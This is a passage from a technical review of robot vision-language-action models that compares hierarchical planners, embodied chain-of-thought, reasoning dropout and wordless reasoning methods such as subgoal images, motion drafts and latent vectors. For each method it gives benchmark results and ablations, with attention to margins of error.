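The full π0.5 model scored highest, ahead of even the human expert, and GPT-4 scored lowest. The second-place version was trained on subtasks but did not generate any at run time, which complicates the case for writing them out. With about 40 attempts per method, the model's small lead over the human could be luck. GPT-4 may have done badly because a good command has to be one that the particular low-level policy can carry out, and GPT-4 had no experience of what the robot could do.

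π0.5 got that experience from people. Expert users steered the robot through household tasks by giving it one spoken-style command at a time, while the already trained low-level policy did the moving. They could see which commands worked and adjust their choices. The resulting examples made up only about 11% of the high-level training data for mobile robots, yet the model did significantly worse without them. Leaving out the web data hurt as well.

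GPT-4 is an old model, so its last place is weak evidence of what current models could do. In the experiments on ARC, a much newer VLM with no robot-specific training substantially improved π0.5's results, although developers had first trained π0.5 to follow that kind of text. The two studies suggest that the high-level model and the policy have to fit each other. Developers can teach the high-level model what the policy can do, or teach the policy to follow a general model's text.

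### Gemini Robotics: a planner above a policy that also thinks

In September 2025, Google DeepMind released a pair of models for planning and controlling a robot. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") is a large general VLM that makes detailed, multi-step plans and can call digital tools. It passes instructions in ordinary language to Gemini Robotics 1.5, a VLA that moves the robot. The VLA also reasons in words before it acts, so the system combines short commands from the planner with written reasoning by the VLA.

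Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives an example of why a planner might need tools. A person asks the robot to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash. The correct bin for each object depends on local rules, so the robot has to look up the rules on the internet, identify the objects and match them to the bins before it moves anything. None of these steps requires fast motor control, and the VLA needs only the result, such as which object goes into which bin.

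In July 2026 the company introduced a second generation. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that breaks a request into steps, has the VLA carry them out, and tracks progress until the task is done. It can handle sequences that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and it can correct course when a step fails. It is also better at recognizing when a task begins and ends. A hierarchical robot depends on this ability, because a planner that wrongly detects that the gripper has closed around a cup will give the next command too early. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, add that a robot needs both accurate spatial reasoning and decisions timed to the speed of the physical world.

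Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on November 10, 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA, with better dexterity, reliability and safety, so the announcement is mainly about the lower level. The division of labor has stayed the same, and the product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, still describes robots that "think and then interact" with their surroundings.

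According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 real-world tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. If the gains in success rate are relative, a 100% gain could be a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

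The company also tested the complete system on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bulk containers into other containers in the order the line needed them. The ER model kept track of the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

As 凤凰网 notes, Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the duration of the task or the pace of the line. A 96% success rate could come from 24 successes in 25 attempts, in which case the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If it came from 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the true rate would be within about one percentage point of 96%. The pilot shows that a planner and a VLA can work together outside the laboratory. It did not test the VLA alone, so we can't tell how much the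 planner contributed.

### What a short command leaves out

The main objection to short commands is that they lose spatial detail. "Pick up the cup" does not specify which of two cups to take, where to grip the handle or how to get past the bottle in front. The ECoT experiments give this objection some support, because the policy that reasoned only about subtasks did clearly worse than the one that wrote the full trace.

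Defenders of short commands can answer that the cup is visible in the low-level policy's camera images, so the text does not need to give its coordinates. A short command is enough when the image and the command together identify one target and one sensible way of reaching it. Otherwise, the high-level policy has to provide more information.

Subtask commands can use more precise words. RT-H's commands are the most precise, since they specify the direction of each movement. According to Physical Intelligence, π0.5 can also follow commands at several levels of detail, from "put the dishes in the sink" to instructions to move in a particular direction. Its training data mixes these levels, and one command in it, "move left arm forward and pick up mitten", specifies the object, the arm and the direction.

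Black and colleagues trained π0.5 to predict the coordinates of boxes around the relevant objects before it predicts the subtask. In the mitten example, the model first locates the mitten and a drawer. This should help it choose a subtask that fits the scene, but the command still refers to the mitten only by name. A system could also pass on the location by adding a point to the command or drawing a path on the camera image.

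#### Pictures and other additions in π0.7

Physical Intelligence's later models have moved toward richer commands. π*0.6 still used a written subtask, but *π0.7* (April 2026) describes a successor that can also receive a subgoal image, which shows what the scene should look like at the end of the current step. The image can show exactly where a pot should end up, which a sentence such as "put the pot on the stove" leaves open.

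Three models work together at run time. The high-level policy turns the user's instruction into a subtask. A smaller world model, which generates images of possible future scenes, turns the subtask into a subgoal image. π0.7 receives the subtask and the image and produces the motion. It consists of a VLM with 4 billion parameters and an action expert with 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

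The prompt can also specify how the robot should work. Labels in the training data record each episode's speed and quality, and whether the commands controlled the robot's joints or the position of its gripper. The developers can then train on slow or clumsy episodes without teaching the robot to work that way, because they prompt it for high speed and quality at run time. The labels also address a weakness of π0.5, whose low-level step learned what to do next but not the manner in which to do it.

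In tests on folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, Physical Intelligence found that π0.7 roughly matched or exceeded the speed of π*0.6 models specialized for each task. These tests measure the whole training method, including data that the specialists generated, so they don't isolate the effect of the subgoal images.

A demonstration with an air fryer is more relevant to the argument for hierarchy. When the developers asked the robot to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person told it what to do one step at a time. After several such sessions, the developers fine-tuned the high-level policy on the person's commands, so nobody had to steer the arms to collect new demonstrations. The policy could then guide the robot through the task without the person.

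The robot thus learned a new task by learning a new sequence of commands, as supporters of hierarchy would hope. However, it already had some relevant training. The developers found two episodes in the training data in which a robot closed an air fryer, as well as related recordings from DROID, and they think the model's web training also contributed. Physical Intelligence presents the air fryer results as videos, which show that this kind of teaching can work but not how often.

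## The view that reasoning should be used in training and skipped when acting

Supporters of a third view hold that reasoning text helps mainly during training, because learning to produce it improves the network's internal representations, the vectors in which it encodes the camera image and the instruction. They think the policy can leave the text out once those vectors contain what the robot needs. The results fit this view when Black and colleagues compared ways of choosing π0.5's commands, since the second-best version had trained on subtasks but wrote none at run time.

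As Zawalski and colleagues argued, a network has to find a cup in the image before it can write down the cup's position. The layers that compute the action use the same vectors that produce the text, so they can use that position even if the network never writes it down. The policy is therefore trained on reasoning traces but outputs actions without writing any reasoning first.

A robot that skips written reasoning when it acts doesn't have to wait for text, and a wrong word can't mislead it. But people have no reasoning to read or edit, and the robot can't write a new plan when something unexpected happens.

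### Three hypotheses and five recipes

Zawalski and colleagues had shown that embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT) raises success rates, but not why. Chen and colleagues proposed three possible reasons. The first is better representations, as in the cup example. The second is an easier learning order. The network can first learn the simple step from "move left" to the matching action, then the harder step from a raw image to an action, which makes it less likely to memorize solutions. The third is extra computation. A trace adds hundreds of tokens, and the network does more computation for each one, so the text might help even if its content did not matter.

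They then designed five training recipes, each of which keeps some of these mechanisms and removes others:

- **Reasoning pre-training** teaches the network only to write traces and afterward only to act. If better representations are the reason, they should carry over.
- **Reasoning co-training** teaches both at once. Half of the examples ask for a trace and half for an action, so the network never sees a trace while it predicts an action.
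- **Reasoning dropout** keeps the ECoT format, with the trace before the action, but deletes a random number of reasoning steps from each training example, sometimes all of them. At run time, software starts the network's output with the word "ACTION:", and the network goes straight to the motion.
- **Reasoning scaffolding** also puts traces before actions and deletes some of them, but the loss does not count the trace's tokens. The network reads traces without learning to write them, which tests the learning-order hypothesis.
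- **Thinking tokens** replace the trace with 50 to 350 periods. They add computation and no information.

Only the thinking tokens remain at run time. The other four recipes produce policies that can act as quickly as a plain VLA.

### Results in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested the recipes with a 1-billion-parameter VLA on three versions of LIBERO-90. The first was the standard benchmark. The second enlarged the regions where objects could start and placed at least one relevant object outside its usual region. The third also added one or two irrelevant objects. Each of the nine policies attempted each of the 90 tasks 50 times in every version, for a total of 121,500 simulated trials.

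| Policy | Standard LIBERO-90 | Average of the three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Full ECoT, with text at run time | 90.8% | 76.6% |
| Reasoning dropout | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| Reasoning pre-training | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Reasoning scaffolding | 84.1% | 70.3% |
| Reasoning co-training | 84.2% | 69.3% |
| Plain VLA | 82.0% | 67.4% |
| Thinking tokens (three amounts) | 78.9–79.8% | 63.4–63.9% |

On average, pre-training scored 5.4 points higher than the plain policy, scaffolding 2.9 and co-training 1.9, while thinking tokens scored 3.8 points lower. Dropout scored 9 points higher and nearly matched full ECoT without generating any reasoning text. With this many attempts, the margin of error on a difference between two averages is only about one point.

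Dropout and scaffolding differ only in whether the network learns to write the traces, and dropout scored 6.1 points higher. Co-training also teaches the network to write traces, but never to predict an action from one, and it scored 7.1 points lower than dropout. The largest gain therefore came from learning to write the reasoning and act on it in the same example. When a network learns the two as separate tasks, it seems to connect them only partly.

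Chen and colleagues suspect that this is also why co-training did worse than pre-training. By the time the network has formed good representations for reasoning, it may already have learned a poor route from images to actions using other parameters. With pre-training, the robot starts learning actions from parameters already shaped by reasoning. They did not examine how the parameters changed, so this is a conjecture. Pre-training also took 100,000 additional steps, but these probably don't explain its advantage, because some policies did almost as well with half the usual training.

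The failure of thinking tokens is evidence that a longer sequence isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out every benefit of extra computation. When a network writes "the cup is left of the gripper", those words become input for its next step, so it can build on an intermediate result. Identical periods can't store a result in this way. The policy was also small, and a larger one might make better use of the extra tokens.

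### Where writing the text still won

The results were different on a real WidowX arm. Chen and colleagues tested four 7-billion-parameter policies trained on BridgeData V2 in 111 trials each. Full ECoT succeeded in 77.5% of trials, reasoning pre-training in 69.4%, dropout in 60.4% and the plain VLA in 50.5%.

The margin of error on these differences is about 12 or 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain ECoT's lead over dropout or pre-training's lead over the plain VLA. It could explain the 8-point gap between ECoT and pre-training and the 10-point gap between dropout and the plain VLA.

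Chen and colleagues used the ECoT policy that Zawalski and colleagues had released as the dropout policy in this test, and ran it with its text switched on and off. That policy had already learned to act without a trace some of the time, because many steps in the Bridge data had no reasoning labels. The 17-point gap is especially informative because the network's weights were identical in both conditions. But nobody tested deliberate dropout on these tasks, and a policy trained with it might lose less performance when the text is off.

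They attribute the difference between the two settings to task variety. LIBERO-90 has only 90 tasks, and the test uses the same instructions as the training data. The plan and object names hardly change within a task, so a network can memorize them, and writing them out adds nothing. Bridge contains thousands of tasks, which leaves much more reasoning to memorize. When the robot acted without writing out its reasoning, it more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Object boxes and reasons for each movement should help prevent both errors.

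Results on individual tasks fit this account, though each task had very few attempts. Judging by the published percentages, the policy put a carrot or mushroom on a raised target in 7 of 12 attempts with its text and 3 of 12 without. It reached for the correct item among ketchup, a wrench and a mallet in 6 of 9 attempts with text and 2 of 9 without, while the pre-trained policy failed all nine. Yet when asked to move a mushroom or carrot to the left or right of the other, the policy succeeded in 6 of 8 attempts with text and all 8 without. Bridge has many instructions containing "left" and "right", so the network may have learned these relations well enough to apply them directly.

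Variety is a plausible explanation, but the two settings also differed in other ways. The simulator supplied exact object positions for the LIBERO traces, while AI models estimated them for Bridge. The LIBERO policy was smaller and executed ten actions per prediction instead of one. An experiment that varied only the number of tasks would be more convincing.

Chen and colleagues recommend full ECoT when success matters more than speed, dropout for a narrow set of tasks and pre-training for a diverse one. Pre-training can also use reasoning labels for images that have no recorded actions. Dropout lets the user switch the written reasoning back on. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) uses it so that a policy that reasons in both words and images can skip some of its written reasoning to save time.

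### ERVLA: a larger model built on this view

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* makes a stronger case for skipping the reasoning text when acting. It presents ERVLA, a model from Tsinghua University, Xiaomi Robotics and several other institutions, trained on about 226 million annotated samples. The developers argue that putting a reasoning trace before an action is fragile, because any mistake in the trace carries over into the action tokens.

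They also found that more data did not help a policy trained with reasoning dropout to write its reasoning and then its action tokens. They gradually added annotated recordings from more sources to its pre-training. With four sources, its scores on the VLABench tracks were 2.2 to 3.6 points lower than without any of this pre-training. Dropout alone was evidently not enough, so ERVLA also changes how the model produces actions.

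#### How it works

ERVLA combines a 4-billion-parameter VLM with a flow-matching action head. As the VLM processes the images and the instruction, each layer stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. The action head reads this cache layer by layer, which gives it more detail than a single summary vector would.

Each training example has a 50% chance of including a reasoning trace, and a marker in the prompt indicates whether to write one. The VLM learns to predict the trace's tokens. Training also updates the VLM's weights using the error in the action head's output, so the VLM learns from both text and motion. In the benchmark tests, the robot acts without writing a trace.

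An auxiliary branch gives the VLM another reason to encode information about movement. The developers add extra tokens after the prompt, from which the VLM has to propose five candidate action chunks. Let dₙ be the average absolute difference between candidate n and the demonstrated chunk. The loss counts only the closest candidate:

candidate loss = min(d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄, d₅)

If the five differences are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is the smallest of them, 0.1, so the other candidates can represent different ways of doing the task, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. The branch also learns to predict the five differences, which requires some judgment of which movement fits the scene.

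The action head can't read these extra tokens. Otherwise it could rely on them instead of learning to use what the VLM has stored about the scene and the instruction. The developers call this restriction knowledge truncation. The robot executes the action head's chunk of actions, not one of the candidates.

#### Benchmark results and ablations

The developers fine-tuned ERVLA on LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus without further training. They also tested it on VLABench after training on that benchmark's demonstrations. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it gets. The following are average success rates:

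| Model | LIBERO-Plus | VLABench |
|---|---|---|
| ERVLA | 86.9% | 53.2% |
| ERVLA, action head can read the extra tokens | 84.7% | 47.2% |
| ERVLA without the auxiliary branch, and action error does not adjust the VLM | 76.5% | 42.6% |
| ERVLA without reasoning in training | 70.8% | 40.9% |
| ERVLA without the auxiliary branch | 61.9% | 39.2% |
| π0.5 | 85.5% | 48.1% |

Training on reasoning raised scores by 16.1 points on LIBERO-Plus and 12.3 on VLABench. The developers kept the rest of the action training the same, so this is good evidence that training on reasoning can help a policy even if it doesn't write out any reasoning when it acts.

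But removing the auxiliary branch lowered scores even more, by 25.0 points on LIBERO-Plus and 14.0 on VLABench. The branch does not involve words, so ERVLA's high score does not come mainly from its reasoning data. Some of the loss comes from an interaction between parts. Without the branch, success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 61.9% to 76.5% when the developers stopped the action head's error from adjusting the VLM. Apparently that error signal harms the VLM's representations unless something else keeps them useful. The version with reasoning and that block on the action head's error, but no branch, did better than the version with the branch and no reasoning. The effects of reasoning and the branch therefore don't simply add, and ranking them by the size of the drop alone would be misleading.

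These ablations test whether reasoning helps in training. They don't compare the trained ERVLA with and without written reasoning as it acts, the kind of comparison Chen and colleagues made on the WidowX arm, so ERVLA might do even better if it wrote out its reasoning on difficult tasks.

ERVLA and π0.5 performed similarly on LIBERO-Plus. ERVLA did better when the camera moved (77.2% against 71.7%) and when the images were noisy (92.3% against 86.4%), while π0.5 was slightly ahead under changes in starting pose, lighting, background and layout. On VLABench, ERVLA led by 8.8 points on new object categories and by 9.8 on the track for instructions that need interpretation. On the common-sense track, where one might expect reasoning to matter most, the two models scored 44.0% and 43.9%. They also differ in VLMs and training data, so none of these gaps isolates the effect of reasoning.

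#### ECoT on newer benchmarks

ERVLA's developers also retested ECoT. It succeeded in 24.3% of the LIBERO-Plus tests overall, 8.6% of those based on long tasks and only 0.3% of those with a changed camera position. In the 2024 experiments, it had handled an unfamiliar camera view almost as well as a familiar one. The training data may explain the difference, since LIBERO shows its scenes from fixed viewpoints, while the Bridge recordings are more varied.

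The low score shows that the original ECoT policy is no longer competitive, but not that its written reasoning caused the low score. WorldVLA, which predicts future images instead of writing sentences, scored 25.0%. The comparison also leaves out a version of the same policy trained without reasoning. ECoT clearly outperformed such a version in both earlier experiments that included one, by Zawalski and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues.

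#### On a real robot

The real-robot test had 20 instructions, such as putting toy cars in a drawer or clearing waste from a table. After fine-tuning on the same roughly ten hours of demonstrations, each model attempted each instruction five times, for a total of 100 trials.

| Type of task | ERVLA | π0.5 | ECoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scene, object named directly | 96% | 97% | 60% |
| Irrelevant or similar objects added | 44% | 45% | 18% |
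| Indirect instruction | 42% | 31% | 10% |
| Several objects and steps | 38% | 35% | 6% |
| Average | 55% | 53% | 24% |

The gap between ERVLA and ECoT is far too large to be chance, but ERVLA's 2-point lead over π0.5 could be, since the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. ERVLA's clearest advantage in success was on indirect instructions, such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", where it led by 11 points. However, each model had only 25 trials on these instructions, so the margin of error is about 26 points.

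Partial credit favors ERVLA somewhat more. Its average progress score was 67, compared with 60 for π0.5, and on tasks with several steps it was 55, compared with 38. ERVLA often completed part of a long task without finishing it. This fits the idea that training on plans and subtasks helps a robot keep going, but π0.5 also trained on subtasks, so we can't tell from this result which kind of reasoning data caused the difference.

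### Does the network have to learn to write?

Chen and colleagues found that a policy benefits most when it acts on the traces it learns to write. Other researchers have had good results with a stricter separation between reasoning and action. *Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026) describes ZR-0, a 2.6-billion-parameter model whose VLM learns to write reasoning that the action head never reads, even in training, so the text can affect the robot only by changing the VLM's weights. The developers want to share knowledge between different robots. Two arms may need different joint movements to lift a cup, but the description of the scene and the list of remaining steps can be the same for both.

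ZR-0 reached 97.8% on the original LIBERO benchmark, compared with 95.7% for a version that skipped its pre-training stage. That stage included reasoning, about 1,000 hours of robot recordings and general image-and-text data, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone. On a real xArm robot, ZR-0 had a higher average progress score than π0.5 (76.0 against 67.8) but did worse at hanging cups on hooks (70.0 against 85.0). The developers suggest that such precise movements may depend more on the amount of action data than on reasoning, but with only ten trials per task, the evidence for this is weak.

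Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, dispense with writing altogether. Their policy learns to make its internal vectors resemble the vectors that a separate, fixed language model produces for a piece of reasoning. Let h be the policy's vector for a short stretch of movement, e the language model's vector for the matching text, and g a small network that converts h into the same format. The training loss is then

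loss = action error + 0.1 × (1 − cos(g(h), e))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the second term is zero when the match is perfect. In the better of two versions, the policy matches each stretch of movement to the text for its own phase. While a hand turns a bottle, for instance, the target is an explanation of the turning, not the earlier grip. After training, the developers discard both g and the language model.

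They tested this in simulation on a bottle-adjusting task, with 100 attempts per policy. A policy trained on the same human demonstrations without reasoning succeeded in 79% of attempts. Success fell to 74% when the policy learned to predict the reasoning text and to 71% when it received the text as input. Matching vectors raised success to 85% with one averaged text vector per episode and to 90% with a separate vector for each phase. Using a trivial instruction as the target instead of the reasoning lowered success to 58%, so the content of the text mattered.

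If this result holds up, the view needs correcting, because text would be a useful source of information about the task but learning to generate it would be an inefficient way to absorb that information. The evidence is weak, though. The drop from 79% to 74% could easily be chance, and the rise to 90% is just outside the margin of error. The reasoning labels covered only one task. On two other simulated tasks, matching by phase raised success from 45% to 54% and from 20% to 26%, but 100 attempts are too few to establish differences that small. Li and colleagues also concede that a policy with its reasoning built into its weights can't replan while it acts.

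The training text may also need to vary with the skill. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) describes a method that adds captions for each step to a VLA's training and needs none at run time. The most useful type of caption differed between basic movements.

*VLA-Δ* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest recent test of text in pre-training. Its model starts from ZR-0's weights and learns to predict how the scene will change, for example that the gripper will touch the mug and lift it off the table. The labels are of three kinds: sentences, structured facts such as positions and contacts, and optical flow, which records how far each point in the image moves between two frames. Fine-tuning then uses only actions, and the robot produces none of these predictions at run time.

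Unlike the ZR-0 ablation, this one includes a version with the same robot data and no additional labels. That version scored 96.45% on LIBERO. Adding sentences raised the score to 97.20%, structured facts to 96.90% and optical flow to 97.35%. Adding all three raised it to 98.40%. The individual gains are too small to rank the labels with confidence, because even with 2,000 attempts per version, the margin of error on a difference would be about one point. But Lu and colleagues got at least as much from optical flow as from sentences, which suggests that a policy can learn better representations from intermediate targets that contain no words.

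## The view that reasoning should use images, motion paths or hidden states instead of sentences

Supporters of a fourth view agree that a robot should reason before it moves, but they doubt that it should reason in sentences. Their policies instead generate an image, a motion path or a few hidden vectors at run time.

Proponents of this view argue that words describe geometry poorly, which is also the main objection to short subtask commands. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, add that sentences are on the wrong time scale. One written step can cover many action chunks, so it gives the policy little information about the chunk it needs now.

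The other complaint is that reasoning in text is slow, because a language model writes one token at a time. In the *Fast-ThinkAct* experiments (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026), a model needed 60 to 70 tokens to write five points along a path. A network that outputs all five points at once avoids most of that delay.

### CoT-VLA: an image of the next goal

*CoT-VLA* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter policy that generates an image of the near future and then the actions meant to bring it about. The robot carries out ten actions, takes a new photo and starts again. A single network, built on a model that could already generate images, produces both the image and the actions. π0.7 also uses subgoal images, but a separate world model generates them.

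The labels for the first step take almost no work to produce, because every recording already contains the later frames. The developers train the network to predict a later frame from an earlier one, often five to ten frames ahead. This doesn't require a record of motor commands, so they could add ordinary videos of people cooking and handling objects, which made up about 7% of the training mixture. The second step requires motor commands, so it uses only robot data.

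During training, the second step receives the real future frame. When the robot acts, that step receives an image generated by the network, which may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on two unfamiliar tasks, with five trials per task and condition. The policy succeeded in 1 of 10 trials with its own images and in 5 of 10 with real goal images from a demonstration. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the policy acts on the image and that poor images reduce its success.

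To isolate the effect of the image, the researchers added CoT-VLA's components one at a time to a plain policy based on the same model. On both LIBERO suites tested, the version with subgoal images did best, ahead of one with every component except those images. The complete system averaged 81.1% on LIBERO, against 76.5% for a fine-tuned OpenVLA, and most of the gain came from the long tasks (69.0% against 53.7%).

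On a real WidowX arm, CoT-VLA's advantage over OpenVLA nearly disappeared. Counting partial credit, CoT-VLA averaged about 61% and OpenVLA about 59% over four kinds of test with ten trials each. Zhao and colleagues attribute some of the failures to grasping errors caused by action chunking. An older system that generated sharper goal images scored only 25%, so image quality alone isn't enough for good performance.

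Pre-training on robot data and videos raised success on a Franka arm from 53.7% to 78.8%. That comparison adds both kinds of data at once, so it can't show how much the videos contributed.

Images are also slow to generate. CoT-VLA has to produce 256 image tokens before each action chunk, which makes it about seven times slower on average than predicting the actions directly.

### MolmoAct: depth and a drawn path

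A policy that predicts a full image has to predict details the robot doesn't need, such as the wallpaper and the tablecloth. *MolmoAct* (2025) describes a policy that predicts depth and a path instead of a full image. It first generates tokens that represent how far each part of the scene is from the camera, then a path across the camera image, and finally the actions.

Path labels are easy to produce because the gripper is visible in the recordings. Huang and colleagues reused about 1.3 million paths that MolmoAct's developers had labeled, and made about 92,000 more for robots with two arms. Following MolmoAct's method, they had a VLM find the grippers in the first frame. Tracking software then followed them through the rest of the video.

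Huang and colleagues report that MolmoAct scored 86.8% on LIBERO, about ten points more than OpenVLA. On Google-robot tasks in the SIMPLER simulator, MolmoAct scored 64.9% and OpenVLA 40.2%. The two models also differ in their underlying VLMs and training data, so these figures don't isolate the value of the depth tokens or the path. MolmoAct was slow, taking 6.7 seconds per decision. A successor, *MolmoAct2* (2026), is aimed at real-world deployment.

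### ACoT-VLA: a rough draft of the motion

*ACoT-VLA* (2026) takes the argument about geometry further. It argues that even an image guides the robot only indirectly, because the policy still has to work out which movement leads to what the image shows. It therefore uses a sequence of actions as the intermediate step.

One system adds a second network to π0.5, about as large as its action head. Both networks read the VLM's stored results for the image and instruction, and use flow matching to turn noise into actions. The added network drafts 15 coarse actions, one for every other time step, which cover 30 steps. The action head then uses this draft to produce the next 10 actions in full detail. A small module also extracts other cues about movement from the VLM's internal results.

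The training loss weights errors in the draft and the final motion equally. Because drafts are unreliable early in training, the action head receives the demonstrator's real trajectory during training and uses generated drafts only at run time.

A second network might help simply by making the policy larger. The developers checked this by enlarging π0.5's action head to the same total size, without a draft. They also matched the total number of denoising steps, the steps from noise to motion:

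| Action generation | Denoising steps | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard head | 10 | 96.6% | 75.7% |
| Double-sized head | 10 | 97.6% | 74.9% |
| Draft plus standard head | 5 + 5 | 97.9% | 83.9% |
| Double-sized head | 20 | 97.5% | 75.1% |
| Draft plus standard head | 10 + 10 | 98.3% | 83.7% |

At equal size and effort, the draft added about nine points on LIBERO-Plus, which is the cleanest evidence for any of the wordless methods. The gains came from changed camera positions (70.3% to 88.7%), changed starting poses (41.7% to 63.5%) and image noise (71.8% to 89.5%). Success under changed lighting and backgrounds fell slightly. Success with reworded instructions did not improve, so a draft of the motion seems to help the robot move correctly but not understand the request.

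However, the baseline in this comparison was weak. The developers trained these versions on LIBERO-Plus with the language model's weights frozen. A released π0.5 model trained only on the original LIBERO scored 85.7% on the same benchmark, higher than any score in the table. The complete ACoT-VLA, also trained on the original LIBERO and without frozen weights, scored 86.6%, a lead of 0.9 points that is about equal to the margin of error. The draft may therefore mostly compensate for a VLM that can't adapt to the robot.

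On real robots, ACoT-VLA averaged 66.7% across wiping, pouring and picking tasks, while π0.5 averaged 61.0%. The team ran only 12 to 40 trials per task, which is too few to establish a six-point gap.

The draft is cheap, at least. On a single consumer GPU, it raised the time per prediction from 91 to 110 milliseconds.

### ThinkAct and Fast-ThinkAct: a plan in hidden vectors

*ThinkAct* (2025) describes a system that combines reasoning in text with hidden states. A VLM reasons about the task and produces a "visual plan latent", a set of internal vectors that encode the intended movement. A separate action model turns the plan into motion. The developers train the VLM by reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that leads to a good predicted path, and freeze it while the action model learns.

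ThinkAct generates about 250 tokens of text before it acts. Huang and colleagues built Fast-ThinkAct to replace that text with six continuous vectors while keeping the benefit of the reasoning.

#### How a text-writing teacher trains the student

Nobody can label what six hidden vectors should contain, so the student model has to learn from a teacher model that reasons in words. Both start as copies of the same 3-billion-parameter vision-language model.

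For each training example, the teacher writes five reasoning traces, and a program scores each one, for instance by how well the resulting path matches the demonstration. Reinforcement learning then trains the teacher to write higher-scoring traces more often. The developers also keep the best trace, τ⁺, and the worst, τ⁻, to train the student.

The student produces its six vectors, z, one after another. A small language model called the verbalizer reads them and estimates how probable each of the two traces is. Let G⁺ be the increase in the log-probability of the best trace when the verbalizer can read z, and G⁻ the same for the worst trace. The loss is

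verbalizer loss = −log σ(0.1 × (G⁺ − G⁻))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the vectors favor neither trace, the loss is 0.69. If G⁺ exceeds G⁻ by 20, it falls to 0.13. The student thus learns to produce vectors from which a reader could reconstruct good reasoning and not bad reasoning.

Two more loss terms tie the vectors to movement. One pulls the student's internal state toward the teacher's at the point where the student gives its answer. The other trains five extra tokens to output five points of the path, all at once. The developers then freeze the student and train an action model to read the stored results for those five tokens. The verbalizer is not needed at run time.

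#### Speed and success

| Model | LIBERO | SIMPLER, Google robot | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkAct, 7 billion parameters | 84.4% | 68.3% | 7.5 s |
| MolmoAct, 7 billion | 86.8% | 64.9% | 6.7 s |
| ThinkAct, 3 billion | 83.1% | 64.7% | 5.7 s |
| Fast-ThinkAct, 3 billion | 89.7% | 68.7% | 0.8 s |

Huang and colleagues report a latency reduction of up to 89.3%, measured against a model more than twice the size of theirs. Against the ThinkAct model of equal size, the reduction is 86%, or a factor of seven. Their model's latency is still 805 milliseconds, which is long for a robot. ACoT-VLA took 112 milliseconds with both of its added modules, although on different hardware.

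The researchers also removed parts of the training and averaged success over LIBERO, SIMPLER and RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Fast-ThinkAct | 68.2% |
| Teacher, reasoning in text | 67.2% |
| Without the verbalizer loss | 66.9% |
| Without the verbalizer loss or the match to the teacher's state | 64.9% |
| Basic training only, with no reasoning stage | 64.7% |

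The six vectors did at least as well as the teacher's full text, adding 3.5 points over basic training compared with 2.5 for the text. These are modest gains for a large increase in complexity. Because the teacher follows ThinkAct's training method, its score also roughly indicates how much that kind of reasoning contributes.

Without the two losses that connect it to the teacher, the student did no better than a model with basic training, even though it still had its six vectors. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they gave a policy meaningless thinking tokens. Extra computation alone isn't enough, and the vectors have to be taught what to contain. Using 30 or 100 vectors gave worse results on LIBERO than using six.

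### Hidden reasoning without a text teacher

Wu and colleagues use no text, even in training. Their model, also based on π0.5, produces up to two "continuous thoughts" and uses them to generate the next 16 actions. A second copy of the policy, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's, replaces the teacher that writes text. This copy has to predict the correct actions from the first policy's thoughts. The idea is that a useful thought should help another model, much as a written explanation helps another reader. Another loss term keeps the thoughts in a compact, regular format that both copies can decode.

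They tested the model on LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark that alters LIBERO's tasks. It averaged 64.0%, against 60.6% for a version without the thoughts and 58.0% for π0.5. Almost all of the improvement from the thoughts came from two kinds of change:

| What changed | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 39.3% | 32.5% |
| The task itself | 37.1% | 28.6% |
| Object appearance | 84.6% | 84.9% |
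| Wording of the instruction | 94.9% | 96.5% |

These are the cases where the robot has to aim somewhere new, so the pattern supports the argument about geometry. Each figure comes from 800 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the first two gaps. But removing the thoughts also removed the regular format and the test by a second copy. When the researchers removed only the format and passed on raw vectors, the average was 59.2%, no better than with no thoughts. As with Fast-ThinkAct, hidden vectors helped only when training gave them a structure.

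The model also did well on a real two-armed robot, completing 18 of 40 long tasks from start to finish, compared with 7 of 40 for π0.5. Wu and colleagues ran it at ten predictions per second on that robot and at two per second on a mobile robot. They don't compare its latency with that of other models.

### Models that predict video and actions together

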